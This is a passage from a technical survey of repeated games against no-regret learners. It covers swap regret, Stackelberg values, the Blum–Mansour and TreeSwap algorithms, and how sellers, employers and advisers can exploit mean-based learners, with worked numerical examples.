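The argument uses only the finished record of play, so it holds however the optimizer chose its moves, even if it reacted to the learner's. If the learner randomizes, Deng and colleagues count each round towards every group in proportion to the probability of that group's action. Hartline offers an intuition from Camara and colleagues. A learner that plays different actions at different times reveals that it had some information about how those times differed, and vanishing swap regret means that it made full use of this information.

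### Learners with two actions

Low ordinary regret protects the learner less because a gain in one group can cancel a loss in another. In the table above, playing Mid throughout would have earned the learner 450 more in the second group but 450 less in the first.

When the learner has only two actions, this cancellation cannot happen, because always playing one action changes only the rounds in which the learner played the other. A no-regret learner then has no swap regret either, so Deng and colleagues conclude that the optimizer cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run, even if the learner runs Hedge. This holds however many actions the optimizer has.

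### How much a little swap regret costs

After any finite number of rounds, a real algorithm has some swap regret left. Its actions may also miss being best responses by a margin that shrinks as the game gets longer. Hartline's version of the proof covers these near misses. Let $W(b, r)$ be the most that the optimizer can earn per round with a mixed strategy to which $b$ is within $r$ of a best response. For $r = 0$, the largest of these values is $V$. For each action, $W(b, r)$ is the solution of a linear program in which $r$ loosens a single constraint, so one can find a constant $C$, which depends on the payoff table, such that $W(b, r) \le V + Cr$ for every action. Applying this to each group and averaging gives

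$$\bar u_O \;\le\; \sum_b \frac{T_b}{T}\,(V + C\rho_b) \;=\; V + C\cdot\frac{\text{SwapReg}}{T} .$$

In the Top/Bottom game, $C$ is 2. If the optimizer plays Top with probability $p$, Mid beats Right by $1 - 2p$, so Right is within $r$ of a best response when $p$ is at least $(1-r)/2$. The optimizer then earns at most $2r$, the value of $2 - 4p$ at $p = (1-r)/2$. The learner's swap regret was 0.45 per round, so the optimizer could earn at most 0.9 per round, which is what the plan earned.

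The constant can be much larger. Hartline gives a game with two actions on each side, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, $\varepsilon$ |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because Right is the learner's best response if the optimizer plays Up with any positive probability, and the optimizer gets nothing when the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer plays Up with probability $r/\varepsilon$, Left gives the learner only $r$ less than Right, and the optimizer gets $r/\varepsilon$ per round for as long as the learner plays Left. So $C = 1/\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.

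Protection can therefore arrive slowly. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the learner runs Hedge, tuned for payoffs between 0 and 1 and for the length of the game. If the optimizer plays Up in every round, Right earns the learner only 0.01 more than Left each round, so the learner shifts to Right slowly. The optimizer averages about 0.40 per round over 10,000 rounds and still 0.08 over a million. If the designer had known that the learner's payoffs never exceed 0.01 and tuned Hedge to that range, the optimizer would average less than 0.01 over the first 10,000 rounds. The delay is thus longest when the learner has little at stake compared with the payoffs its designer had in mind.

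### Building a learner with low swap regret

With three or more actions, Hedge can have large swap regret. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. In Hartline's presentation, a learner with $k$ actions runs $k$ copies of the algorithm, one for each action, and does the following in every round:

1. Each copy recommends a mixed strategy. The learner writes these recommendations as the rows of a $k \times k$ matrix.
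2. The learner finds a *stationary distribution* of the matrix, a mixed strategy $y$ that satisfies $y = \sum_b y_b\, q_b$, where $q_b$ is the recommendation of the copy for action $b$.
3. The learner draws its action from $y$.
4. The learner reports the round's payoffs to every copy, after multiplying them by $y_b$ for the copy of action $b$.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The copy for A assigns probability 0.9 to A, and the copy for B assigns probability 0.3 to A. The stationary distribution plays A with probability 0.75, since $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. If A then has a payoff of 1 and B has a payoff of 0, the copy for A receives payoffs of 0.75 for A and 0 for B, and the copy for B receives 0.25 for A and 0 for B.

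Because $y$ is stationary, the learner plays each action with the same probability whether it draws the action directly from $y$ or draws a copy from $y$ and follows that copy's recommendation. Its expected payoff is therefore the sum of the copies' expected payoffs, each weighted by that copy's share, which is the probability of drawing it. The share of the copy for $b$ is also the probability that the learner plays $b$.

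Each copy is a no-regret algorithm, so on its shares it earns at least as much as any single action would have, minus its regret $R$. For the copy of action $b$, this means that replacing $b$ with any fixed alternative wherever the learner played it would have gained at most $R$. Every replacement rule picks one alternative for each of the $k$ actions, so adding the $k$ bounds shows that the learner's swap regret is at most $kR$.

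With suitable copies the bound improves. If each copy's regret depends only on the amount of play credited to it, and these amounts add up to $T$, the average swap regret is at most

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{k \ln k}{T}} ,$$

where $h$ is again the width of the payoff range. For the learner in the Top/Bottom game, this is about 0.07 after 10,000 rounds. Since $C = 2$ there, no optimizer can average more than about 0.15 per round against it, and after a million rounds the limit is about 0.015.

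### The Top/Bottom plan again

Suppose that the optimizer tries its old plan of 500 Tops and 500 Bottoms against this kind of learner. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each copy follow its own leader. The learner plays Left for the first 550 rounds, as before, and all of their payoffs go to the Left copy. The copies' totals then develop like this:

| | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total |
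|---|---|---|---|
| Left copy after round 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| Right copy after round 550 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right copy after round 551 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In round 551 the learner switches to Right, and the optimizer earns 2. But the Right copy has no record of the 500 Top rounds that put Mid so far behind. One round of Bottom puts Mid ahead in that copy's totals, so it recommends Mid. Within another round or two the learner is playing Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 in each remaining round, ending with a total near −900 instead of +900. Hartline points out that a mean-based learner does not switch in time because it keeps one running total per action for the whole game.

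Copies that run Hedge react less sharply. They start by mixing all three actions, so the Right copy receives feedback from some of the early Top rounds, and Mid has a deficit to make up after the switch. This delay can matter in a game of 1,000 rounds. Its share of the game shrinks toward zero as games get longer, because the Right copy would have accumulated regret for not recommending Left if the learner had kept playing Right against Top.

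### Menus and the converse

Low swap regret is sufficient for protection. To show that it is also necessary, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a learning algorithm by the outcomes an opponent can bring about against it. They represent the outcome of a game as a joint distribution of play, which is the share of rounds in which each pair of actions occurred. In the plan against Follow the Leader, the shares are 50% Top and Left, 5% Bottom and Left, and 45% Bottom and Right. These shares determine both players' average payoffs, regardless of the order of play. The algorithm's *menu* is the set of all joint distributions that an optimizer can bring about in the long run, together with all mixtures of them. Planning against the algorithm then means picking the point on the menu with the highest payoff for the optimizer.

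The optimizer can play any mixed strategy $x$ forever, so for each $x$ the menu must contain a point where the optimizer plays $x$ and the learner independently plays some reply. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every closed convex set with this property is the menu of some algorithm. They first use a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell, which implies that a learner can drive the running average of play into any such set. This gives an algorithm whose menu lies inside the set but may be smaller.

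The construction enlarges the menu by letting the optimizer signal at the start, through a short code in its moves, which point of the larger set it wants. Both players then follow a fixed schedule that leads to that point. If the optimizer departs from the schedule, the learner returns to the original algorithm for the rest of the game.

The menu of a learner with no swap regret consists of all pairs in which the learner's action is a best response to the optimizer's mixed strategy, plus all mixtures of such pairs. This follows from grouping the rounds by the learner's action, because in any group that makes up a lasting share of the game, that action must be a best response to the optimizer's average play. The optimizer's payoff from a mixture is an average of its payoffs from the pairs, so no mixture beats the best single pair, which gives it the Stackelberg value.

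If none of the learner's actions is redundant, every no-regret learner's menu also contains these pairs, because the optimizer can produce each one, or come arbitrarily close, by playing a fixed strategy. The no-swap-regret menu is therefore the smallest that a no-regret algorithm can have, and all no-swap-regret algorithms share it. In the long run, an optimizer can achieve the same outcomes against Blum and Mansour's construction as against any other algorithm with no swap regret.

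Suppose a no-regret algorithm has lasting swap regret in some game. Its menu then contains a point outside the no-swap-regret menu. Because the no-swap-regret menu is closed and convex, a flat surface separates it from that point. We can therefore assign each cell of the payoff table a number so that the outside point has a higher average than every point of the no-swap-regret menu. An optimizer with these numbers as its payoffs earns more at the outside point than its Stackelberg value, so the algorithm is manipulable. The optimizer's payoffs in the Top/Bottom game are one such set of numbers, averaging 0.9 at the point the plan reaches and at most 0 anywhere on the no-swap-regret menu.

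Together with Deng and colleagues' theorem, this proves that in two-player games a no-regret algorithm is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues credit the converse to a 2022 paper by Yishay Mansour and others. The converse guarantees only that some optimizer could profit from a learner with swap regret. A Hedge learner, for example, concedes no lasting advantage if all its opponents have directly opposed interests, because its games are then constant-sum.

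### Measuring protection by distance

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, use the same geometry to measure how manipulable an algorithm is after a finite number of rounds. The further its menu extends beyond the no-swap-regret menu, the more some optimizer can gain. If the squares of the optimizer's payoffs add up to at most 1, the largest possible gain equals that distance. Swap regret is a less accurate measure because it depends on the units of the learner's payoffs. Multiplying those payoffs by 100 also multiplies the learner's swap regret by 100, but it doesn't change the optimizer's opportunities.

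A learner can also reduce this distance directly. Blackwell's theorem provides an algorithm that brings the average of play to within $2/\sqrt{T}$ of the no-swap-regret menu. If the optimizer has $m$ actions with payoffs between −1 and 1 and the learner has $n$, the optimizer then averages at most

$$V + 2\sqrt{\frac{mn}{T}} .$$

In Hartline's two-by-two game, this is 0.04 after 10,000 rounds for any $\varepsilon$, compared with the 0.40 that the optimizer earned against the badly tuned Hedge. But the learner has to observe the optimizer's moves and know its own payoff table, whereas Blum and Mansour's construction needs only the payoff that each action would have earned in each round.

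### How fast swap regret can fall

Guaranteeing low swap regret takes many rounds when the learner has many actions. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has 1,000 actions. To guarantee average regret of at most 0.1 per round, Hedge needs about 2,800 rounds for ordinary regret, while Blum and Mansour's method needs about 2.8 million for swap regret. With $k$ actions, the number of rounds grows with $\ln k$ for Hedge and with $k \ln k$ for Blum and Mansour's method. In a game such as poker, where an action is a complete plan for every situation that might arise, $k$ is far too large for Blum and Mansour's method.

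In 2023 two teams independently found a way around this. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, call their algorithm TreeSwap, and Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, obtained similar bounds. TreeSwap runs copies of a no-regret algorithm at several speeds. With three levels and a million rounds, it can work like this:

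- At the slowest level, one copy runs for the whole game and changes its recommendation every 10,000 rounds.
- At the middle level, a new copy starts every 10,000 rounds and changes its recommendation every 100 rounds.
- At the fastest level, a new copy starts every 100 rounds and changes its recommendation every round.

The learner always plays an equal mixture of the three current recommendations.

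Each level keeps its recommendation fixed for a block of rounds, so the best a replacement rule can do at that level is play the best single action in each block. At the next level, a fresh copy runs during each block and, because it has little regret, earns nearly as much as that action. Swapping could therefore have gained a level at most slightly more than the next level's earnings minus its own. When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the difference between the last level's earnings and the first's, which is at most 1. With $d$ levels, the average swap regret is at most $1/d$ plus the regret of a single copy. The number of actions, $k$, matters only through the number of updates each copy needs, which grows with $\ln k$.

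TreeSwap's drawback is its number of rounds, which equals the number of updates per copy raised to the power $d$. For an average swap regret of 0.5, three levels are enough. With $2^{1000}$ actions, TreeSwap needs about $10^{15}$ rounds, while Blum and Mansour's bound has more than 300 digits. With a million actions, however, Blum and Mansour's method needs about 220 million rounds and TreeSwap about 8 billion. Greater accuracy requires more levels, and the number of rounds rises exponentially. TreeSwap therefore helps most when the number of actions is enormous and low accuracy is acceptable. But an average swap regret of 0.5 is a weak defence, since the optimizer could gain $C$ times that amount.

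Dagan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. To bring its average swap regret down to $\delta$, any learner needs either roughly $k/\delta^2$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, or a number exponential in a power of $1/\delta$, whichever is smaller. In their proof, the actions are the nodes of a binary tree. The opponent moves through the tree's branches from left to right and in each round rewards one node on the current branch, choosing deeper nodes more often. If the learner plays some node, the next node down would have earned slightly more. The learner could make up for this later, when the current branch no longer includes the lower node but still includes the upper one. To prevent that, the opponent tosses a coin halfway through each node's time on the branch to decide whether to move that node's reward to a twin action.

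For learners that see only the payoff of the action they took, the best earlier algorithms needed about $k^2 \ln k/\delta^2$ rounds. Dagan and colleagues reduced this to roughly $k$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, for any fixed accuracy. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) covers learners whose actions combine many yes-or-no choices, such as which road segments to include in a route. Unless the game is extremely long compared with the number of these choices, some opponent can force a total swap regret of order $T/\log^6 T$. Average swap regret then falls no faster than $1/\log^6 T$, so even a thousandfold increase in rounds may bring little improvement.

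Total swap regret can grow much more slowly when all the players are learning. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021) proved that the total swap regret of Blum and Mansour's algorithm then grows only as a power of $\log T$. This rate depends on the other players changing their behaviour smoothly. A learner facing an optimizer cannot count on this rate, because an optimizer can change its behaviour abruptly, as it does in the Top/Bottom plan.

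Learners with infinitely many actions can still have low swap regret if their payoffs have enough structure. Suppose the learner chooses a single number each round, and its losses are a convex function of that number, meaning that the graph never bends downward. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) reduces the total swap regret over $T$ rounds from about $T^{2/3}$ to about $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, this is a drop from the order of 10,000 to the order of 1,000.

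When the learner chooses a point in $d$ dimensions, researchers often settle for *linear* swap regret, which considers only replacement rules that are linear functions of the learner's choice. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) proves that no algorithm can guarantee linear swap regret below order $d\sqrt{T}$ when the number of rounds $T is large compared with $d$. An algorithm from 2008 achieves this rate but is too slow to be practical. The 2026 paper gives an efficient algorithm with a better bound than earlier efficient ones. In games described by a payoff table, linear swap regret is the same as swap regret, so keeping it low fully protects the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that it is weaker in games with private information or sequential moves, where a learner can have no linear swap regret and still be manipulable.

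## Sellers, employers and advisers facing a learning agent

In the games so far, the optimizer chooses rows from a fixed payoff table. A seller has more control because it decides what each bid buys and at what price, and can change these terms every round. Employers have similar control over pay, and advisers over information. All three can exploit a mean-based learner much as the optimizer does in the Top/Bottom game, by making an action rewarding until its total payoff is large, then profiting while that total runs down.

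### Free goods first, high prices later

Braverman and colleagues work through an example in which a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer. Only the buyer sees the item's value to them, which on average is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter, for an overall average of 1/2. The buyer can always bid 0 and pay nothing, so a no-regret buyer does not make lasting losses, and the seller cannot collect more than 1/2 per round in the long run.

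With a fixed price, the seller earns at most 1/4 per round. A price of 1/4 sells every time, a price of 1/2 sells half the time and a price of 1 sells a quarter of the time, so each earns an average of 1/4 per round. Roger Myerson's 1981 work implies that no other selling method earns more from a buyer who responds optimally to known terms.

Suppose instead that the buyer is mean-based and tracks, for each possible value, what each bid would have earned so far. The game lasts 1,200 rounds, and the buyer can bid 0 or 1 in each. A bid of 0 gets nothing, while a bid of 1 always gets the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 after that.

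| Buyer's value | Probability | Total for bidding 1 after round 600 | Change per round at a price of 1 | Buyer bids 1 until round | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 150 | −3/4 | 800 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 300 | −1/2 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 | 150 |

The seller collects 400, compared with 300 from the best fixed price. The extra revenue comes from rounds in which the buyer pays 1 for an item it values at 1/4 or 1/2. At these two values the buyer ends with a total payoff of zero, so it has no regret about bidding 1 instead of 0.

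### Taking the whole surplus

The items would be worth 600 in total if the buyer received one every round, so this seller misses out on 200. The buyer gains 150 of this from free items in rounds when its value is 1. The other 50 is lost because, after round 800, the buyer no longer buys when its value is 1/4.

Braverman and colleagues' full construction recovers almost all of both amounts by opening a series of options. Each option is closed at first, then offers the item for free for a small share of the remaining rounds, then costs 1 until the end. The next option opens just as the previous one stops being free. With a share of 10% and 1,000 rounds, the first option is free in rounds 1–100, the second in rounds 101–190 and the third in rounds 191–271.

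For a buyer whose value is 1/2, the first option has a total of 50 by round 100. Each later round subtracts 0.5 from that total and adds 0.5 to the second option's, so the totals are equal after 50 rounds. The buyer pays 1 in each of those rounds and then moves to the second option, which stays free for another 40. When the second option starts to charge, the buyer stays with it for 45 rounds before moving to the third. The buyer pays in 50 + 45 + 40.5 + … rounds, a sum that approaches 500. It gets the item in every round and pays in about half of them, so its average payment is close to its value.

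The same thing happens at other values. At a value of 1/4 the buyer pays in 25 + 22.5 + … rounds, or nearly 250. At a value of 1 it never leaves the first option and pays in 900 rounds. With 22 options the seller collects about 90% of the buyer's value, or 0.45 per round on average. Shorter free periods with more options bring that share as close to 100% as the seller likes in a long enough game. The seller can fix the schedule in advance without knowing how the buyer's values are distributed.

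Selling to several learning buyers is harder, because the seller must also find out who values the item most. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, solve this by splitting the game into phases. In the first half of each phase, the seller runs a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Buyers do best by bidding their true values, so they build up a high total payoff for those bids. In the second half, the seller runs the same auction but adds surcharges that use up the accumulated payoffs. After some setup phases, the seller sells to the highest-value buyer in almost every round and collects almost the full value. Cai and colleagues call this auction "fairly impractical" and do not intend it as a guide for real sellers.

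### Buyers who never overbid

These schemes all work only if the buyer considers bids above its value. Such bids never help in ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, so a sensible buyer may rule them out. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller can still earn more than the best fixed price would bring when a mean-based buyer never bids above its value, by running a first-price auction with a minimum bid that falls over time.

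In the 1,200-round example, the seller requires a bid of at least 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and at least 1/4 after that, and the buyer pays what it bids.

- At a value of 1/4, the buyer can buy only in the last 800 rounds, at a price of 1/4. The expected revenue is 100.
- At a value of 1/2, it pays 1/2 until round 400 and 1/4 afterwards. This also brings in 100. (The seller has to charge slightly less than 1/2 in the early rounds, or the buyer would gain nothing by bidding.)
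- At a value of 1, it keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, which brings in 150. The higher bid has a total of 200 by round 400, and the lower bid then catches up by only 1/4 per round, so it needs all of the remaining 800 rounds.

The total is 350, halfway between what the fixed price and the first scheme earn. The gaps can be much larger. Braverman and colleagues give a family of value distributions with values up to $H$ times the lowest. For these distributions, the best fixed price earns 1, the best falling minimum earns an amount of order $\ln \ln H$, and the buyer's average value is of order $\ln H$.

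A linear program finds the best auction for one such buyer, but Cai and colleagues found that this approach does not extend easily to several buyers. With several, a falling minimum bid is not always optimal. The seller can also sometimes achieve either of two sets of outcomes but not a mixture of them, so no linear program can describe exactly what is possible.

### When the optimizer is a rival bidder

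A learning bidder may also face a rival who knows its algorithm. In *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, Rubinstein and Zhao (2024) study a mean-based no-regret learner bidding against an optimizer. The optimizer's ability to beat the Stackelberg value depends on whether it knows what the item is worth to the learner.

If the learner's value is fixed and public, the optimizer cannot earn much more by changing its strategy over time than by committing to a fixed mix of bids. The optimizer profits only in rounds it wins, so it loses nothing by replacing its losing bids with 0. This change only makes low bids look better to the learner, so it never leads the learner to bid more later. The optimizer's remaining positive bids all win, and in every other round the learner could have won with a bid of 0, if ties go its way. The learner would therefore have earned at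 least as much by always bidding 0. Since the learner has no regret, 0 is nearly a best response to the optimizer's overall mix of bids, and the optimizer could have earned about as much by committing to that mix from the start.

The argument fails when the learner's value varies and only the learner sees it. Suppose the item is worth 1 to the optimizer and 2, 4 or 8 to the learner. A learner with a value of 8 loses a lot whenever it misses the item, so it bids 0 only if a bid of 0 nearly always wins. No fixed strategy lets the optimizer win rarely enough to keep this learner bidding 0 and also often enough to profit from a learner with a value of 2.

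The optimizer can do both by changing its strategy over time. In Rubinstein and Zhao's construction, it first bids 0 for half of all rounds, then makes positive bids in another 7%. The learner bids 0 in all these rounds, whatever its value, so the positive bids win. The optimizer then makes positive bids in the next 10% of rounds, winning when the learner's value is 2 or 4, and in the final 33%, winning when it is 2. Rubinstein and Zhao extend this to longer lists of values, each double the one before. The ratio of the optimizer's earnings to the Stackelberg value then grows at least in proportion to the number of values.

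### Simple bidding rules that resist

In the first selling scheme, when the buyer's value is 1/2, it mistakenly keeps buying at a price of 1 until the last round. When its value is 1/4, its totals lead it to stop by round 800. If it had also stopped then at a value of 1/2, its total for that value would have been 200 instead of 0.

Braverman and colleagues build a no-regret algorithm that avoids this. It runs a separate copy of a standard algorithm for each value and lets each copy also choose "bid as I would if my value were $v'$", for each lower value $v'$. The buyer then has no regret about not imitating a lower-value version of itself. Similarly, in a truthful auction, no buyer gains by reporting a lower value. The buyer's average purchases and payments therefore look like those of a truthful auction, which cannot bring in more revenue than the best fixed price.

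A simpler method needs no extra options. Instead of keeping separate totals for each value, the bidder learns how often to make each bid and always assigns its higher bids to its higher values. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, credits the idea to Rachitesh Kumar, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan, who used it with online gradient descent in 2024.

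With a single positive bid, the bidder only has to learn one number, the share $q$ of rounds in which it buys. If $q = 1/4$ in the example above, it buys only when its value is 1. Let $v(q)$ be the lowest value at which it buys, and $p_t$ the price in round $t$. Raising $q$ slightly adds purchases at that lowest value, so the algorithm's reward for doing so is $v(q) - p_t$. The seller's expected revenue in the round is

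$$q\,p_t \;=\; q\,v(q) \;-\; q\,[\,v(q) - p_t\,].$$

The first term on the right is the revenue from a fixed price of $v(q)$, which is at most the revenue from the best fixed price. The bracket is the algorithm's reward for raising $q$, so the second term subtracts what the algorithm earns in that round. Keeping $q$ at 0 throughout would earn 0, so a no-regret algorithm's total earnings cannot fall far below 0. The seller's total revenue therefore exceeds that of the best fixed price by at most the algorithm's regret.

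Against the scheme with 600 free rounds, this bidder soon buys every time, even at its lowest value of 1/4. Its total for buying reaches about 150 by round 600 and falls to zero near round 800. From then on it buys only when its value is 1. In a long game with the same proportions, the seller collects 200 points per 1,200 rounds before the bidder cuts back and 100 afterwards. The total of 300 is exactly what the best fixed price would bring.

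Kumar, Schneider and Sivan proved their result for gradient descent in first-price auctions with changing minimum bids. Zhao proves that any no-regret algorithm works, including Hedge, even if the seller changes the auction's rules every round. The rules only have to ensure that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and that a bid of 0 costs nothing. With $n$ bidders and $K$ possible bids, the seller's revenue over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best truthful auction by at most $O(n\sqrt{T \ln K})$. The seller can exploit Hedge when a bidder runs it separately for each value, but not when the bidder uses it to learn how often to make each bid. Zhao's guarantee limits only the seller's revenue in auctions, so these algorithms may still be manipulable in other games.

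### A contract that stops paying

In a contract, the optimizer is the employer, or *principal*, and the learner is the worker, or *agent*. The principal sees whether a project succeeds but not how hard the agent tried, so it pays the agent a share of what a success is worth. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a success is worth 1 to the principal and the agent has three levels of effort.

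| | No effort | Some effort | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the agent | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Chance of success | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The agent makes some effort once its share reaches 1/3 and full effort once it reaches 2/3. The principal keeps $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{3}$ per round with a share of 1/3 and $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}$ with a share of 2/3, so the two tie as the best fixed contracts.

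Against a mean-based agent the principal can do better by paying slightly more than 2/3 for half the game and nothing after that. Over 1,200 rounds, the totals for the three levels of effort develop roughly like this:

| After round | No effort | Some effort | Full effort | Principal's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 | 500 |

While the principal pays, full effort is slightly ahead. When payment stops, full effort loses 1/2 per round and some effort loses only 1/6, so the agent soon switches from full effort to some effort. It then works unpaid for almost 600 rounds, until its earlier gains from that level of effort are gone. The principal earns 500, compared with 400 under a fixed contract, and the agent ends with about zero.

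A mean-based agent responds to the average share it has been offered so far. That average is 2/3 at round 600 and falls gradually to 1/3 at round 1,200, when the agent would stop working. Guruganesh and colleagues use the term "free-fall" contract for one that offers a single share for part of the game and then nothing. They prove that when the principal pays a share of output, no other sequence of shares does better against mean-based agents in general. The principal can also compute the best share and stopping time efficiently, whereas no efficient method is known for finding the best plan in general games.

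Part of the proof shows that the agent's effort never needs to rise during the game. As the average share changes, it crosses the thresholds between effort levels one at a time, so the agent cannot skip a level. Guruganesh and colleagues then show how to rewrite any plan in which effort rises as one in which it only falls, at no loss to the principal. The theorem also covers projects with many possible outcomes, provided the principal only scales a single payment scheme up or down. A principal that can change the scheme in other ways can sometimes earn more.

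The principal has to know when the game will end. If the example continues past round 1,200 and the principal still pays nothing, the agent stops working, and by round 1,500 the principal's average has fallen back to the 1/3 that a fixed contract would earn. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage a principal can guarantee over the best fixed contract shrinks toward zero as the range of possible end dates widens, though some advantage remains for any limited range. The agent doesn't need to know the end date, because it can use a no-regret algorithm that works for any length of game.

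### When both sides gain

Braverman and colleagues left open whether a buyer could benefit from using an exploitable algorithm. Guruganesh and colleagues show that an agent working under a contract can. In a non-negligible share of contract problems, both the principal and a mean-based agent earn more under the principal's best changing contract than under the best fixed one, by a factor that can be arbitrarily large.

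An example with four levels of effort shows how this can happen:

| | None | Light | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the agent | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chance of success | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

The best fixed contract pays the agent a 5% share, just enough to induce light effort. The principal earns 0.57 per round and the agent earns nothing. Medium effort would require a 20% share and full effort a 50% share, and the extra successes would not earn the principal enough to cover the larger payments.

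Suppose instead that the principal pays slightly over 50% for the first 400 of 1,000 rounds, then nothing. The agent makes full effort while it is paid and gains about 120. It then drops to medium effort and loses 0.05 per round, or 30 over the remaining 600 rounds, so it ends with about 90. The principal earns 200 in the first phase and 420 in the second, or 0.62 per round. Paying the early share for the whole game would be too expensive, but paying it for 400 rounds is worthwhile because it also buys 600 rounds of unpaid medium effort. The principal stops paying just late enough for the agent to stay at medium effort until the end.

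If the agent had low swap regret, the principal could do no better than the fixed contract, and the agent would earn nothing here. In other cases, the mean-based agent loses when the principal changes the contract. In the three-level example, it would have kept earning 1/6 per round if the principal had kept paying 2/3.

### An adviser who reverses its signals

An adviser knows something the learner does not, but sets neither prices nor pay. Economists call this setting *Bayesian persuasion*. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2025) shows that the plan from the Top/Bottom game works here too. In the version below, each round is in state A or B with equal probability. The adviser sees the state and sends signal 1 or 2, and the client then chooses an action. The adviser's payoff comes first in each cell.

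| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | 0, 0.1 | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **State B** | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

A fixed signalling rule cannot earn the adviser anything if the client understands it. The client chooses Right only after a signal that leaves B no more likely than A, and Right then gives the adviser at most 0 on average.

Suppose that the client is mean-based and keeps separate totals for each signal. For the first 1,000 of 2,000 rounds, the adviser sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B. Then it swaps them. Signal 1 therefore comes with state A about 500 times and then with state B about 500 times, just as the optimizer in the earlier game played 500 Tops and then 500 Bottoms. The adviser earns up to 900 points in these rounds. After signal 2 the client keeps choosing Mid, which gives the adviser nothing, so the adviser averages up to 0.45 per round. Lin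 and Chen let the payoff of 0.1 shrink, which brings the average close to 1/2. (Their printed table gives the adviser −2 for Mid in state A, which would cancel the profit, but their calculation uses 0, as here.)

### How regret limits gains and losses

Lin and Chen also prove bounds that cover contracts, persuasion and ordinary payoff-table games together. Let $V$ again be the Stackelberg value. The agent's regret and swap regret now allow a different replacement for each signal. Against any no-regret agent, the principal can secure at least

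$$V - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{Reg}}{T}}\right)$$

per round with a fixed strategy. Against an agent with low swap regret, it cannot earn more than

$$V + O\!\left(\frac{\text{SwapReg}}{T}\right),$$

even if it knows the state and sees the agent's mixed strategy before choosing its own. The upper bound extends the resistance theorem for payoff-table games to these other settings.

The two bounds differ greatly when regret is small. If average regret falls to a hundredth of its former level, the possible gain above $V$ falls to a hundredth, but the possible loss below $V$ falls only to a tenth. An example from Lin and Chen shows why. An adviser earns 1 whenever a client accepts a project. The client earns 1 for accepting a good project, loses 1 for accepting a bad one and gets 0 for refusing. Suppose 30% of projects are good. The adviser's best fixed rule is to recommend all the good projects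 and an equal number of bad ones. The client is then indifferent between accepting and refusing a recommended project. By convention the client accepts, so the adviser earns 0.6 per round.

A learning client with an average regret of 0.0015 might refuse many of these recommendations, since it loses nothing by refusing. The adviser can prevent this by recommending fewer bad projects. If it recommends 57% of all projects instead of 60%, the client gains about 0.053 on average from each one it accepts. The client can then refuse at most $0.0015/0.053$, or about 2.8% of all projects, without exceeding its regret, so it still accepts about 54%. Cutting more bad projects would reduce refusals further, but the adviser would also make fewer recommendations. At the best compromise, the adviser loses an amount proportional to the square root of the client's regret. Lin and Chen prove that no strategy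 avoids a loss of this order against every client with low swap regret.

The client's mistakes can also favour the adviser, but the client loses much more from these. The adviser averages 0.6 when the client accepts whenever it is indifferent. To earn more, the adviser needs the client to accept additional bad projects, and the client loses a full point on each. With a regret of 0.0015 per round, the client can accept them in at most 0.15% of rounds, so the adviser's average cannot exceed 0.6015.

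The constants in these bounds grow when the principal can make the agent prefer some action by only a small margin, and even a little regret can then matter a lot. In persuasion, the constants also grow when one of the states is rare.

Lin and Chen's upper bound holds only if the agent has no private information, but the buyers in the auctions above privately know their values. Low swap regret over bids alone, learned separately for each value, would not be enough to protect them.

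## Private information, budgets and several learners at once

A buyer can run a separate learning algorithm for each value an item might have, keep each one's swap regret at zero, and still overpay. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small example. In each round a seller sets a price of 0 or 1. The item is worth 1/4 or 1/2 to the buyer, with equal probability, and only the buyer sees which. The buyer decides whether to buy before seeing the price.

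### A plan instead of an action

With a fixed strategy, the seller earns at most 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. It can earn this maximum by charging 1 in a random quarter of the rounds, so the buyer accepts at both values. Suppose the seller instead uses the scheme from the last section, 600 free rounds followed by 600 at a price of 1.

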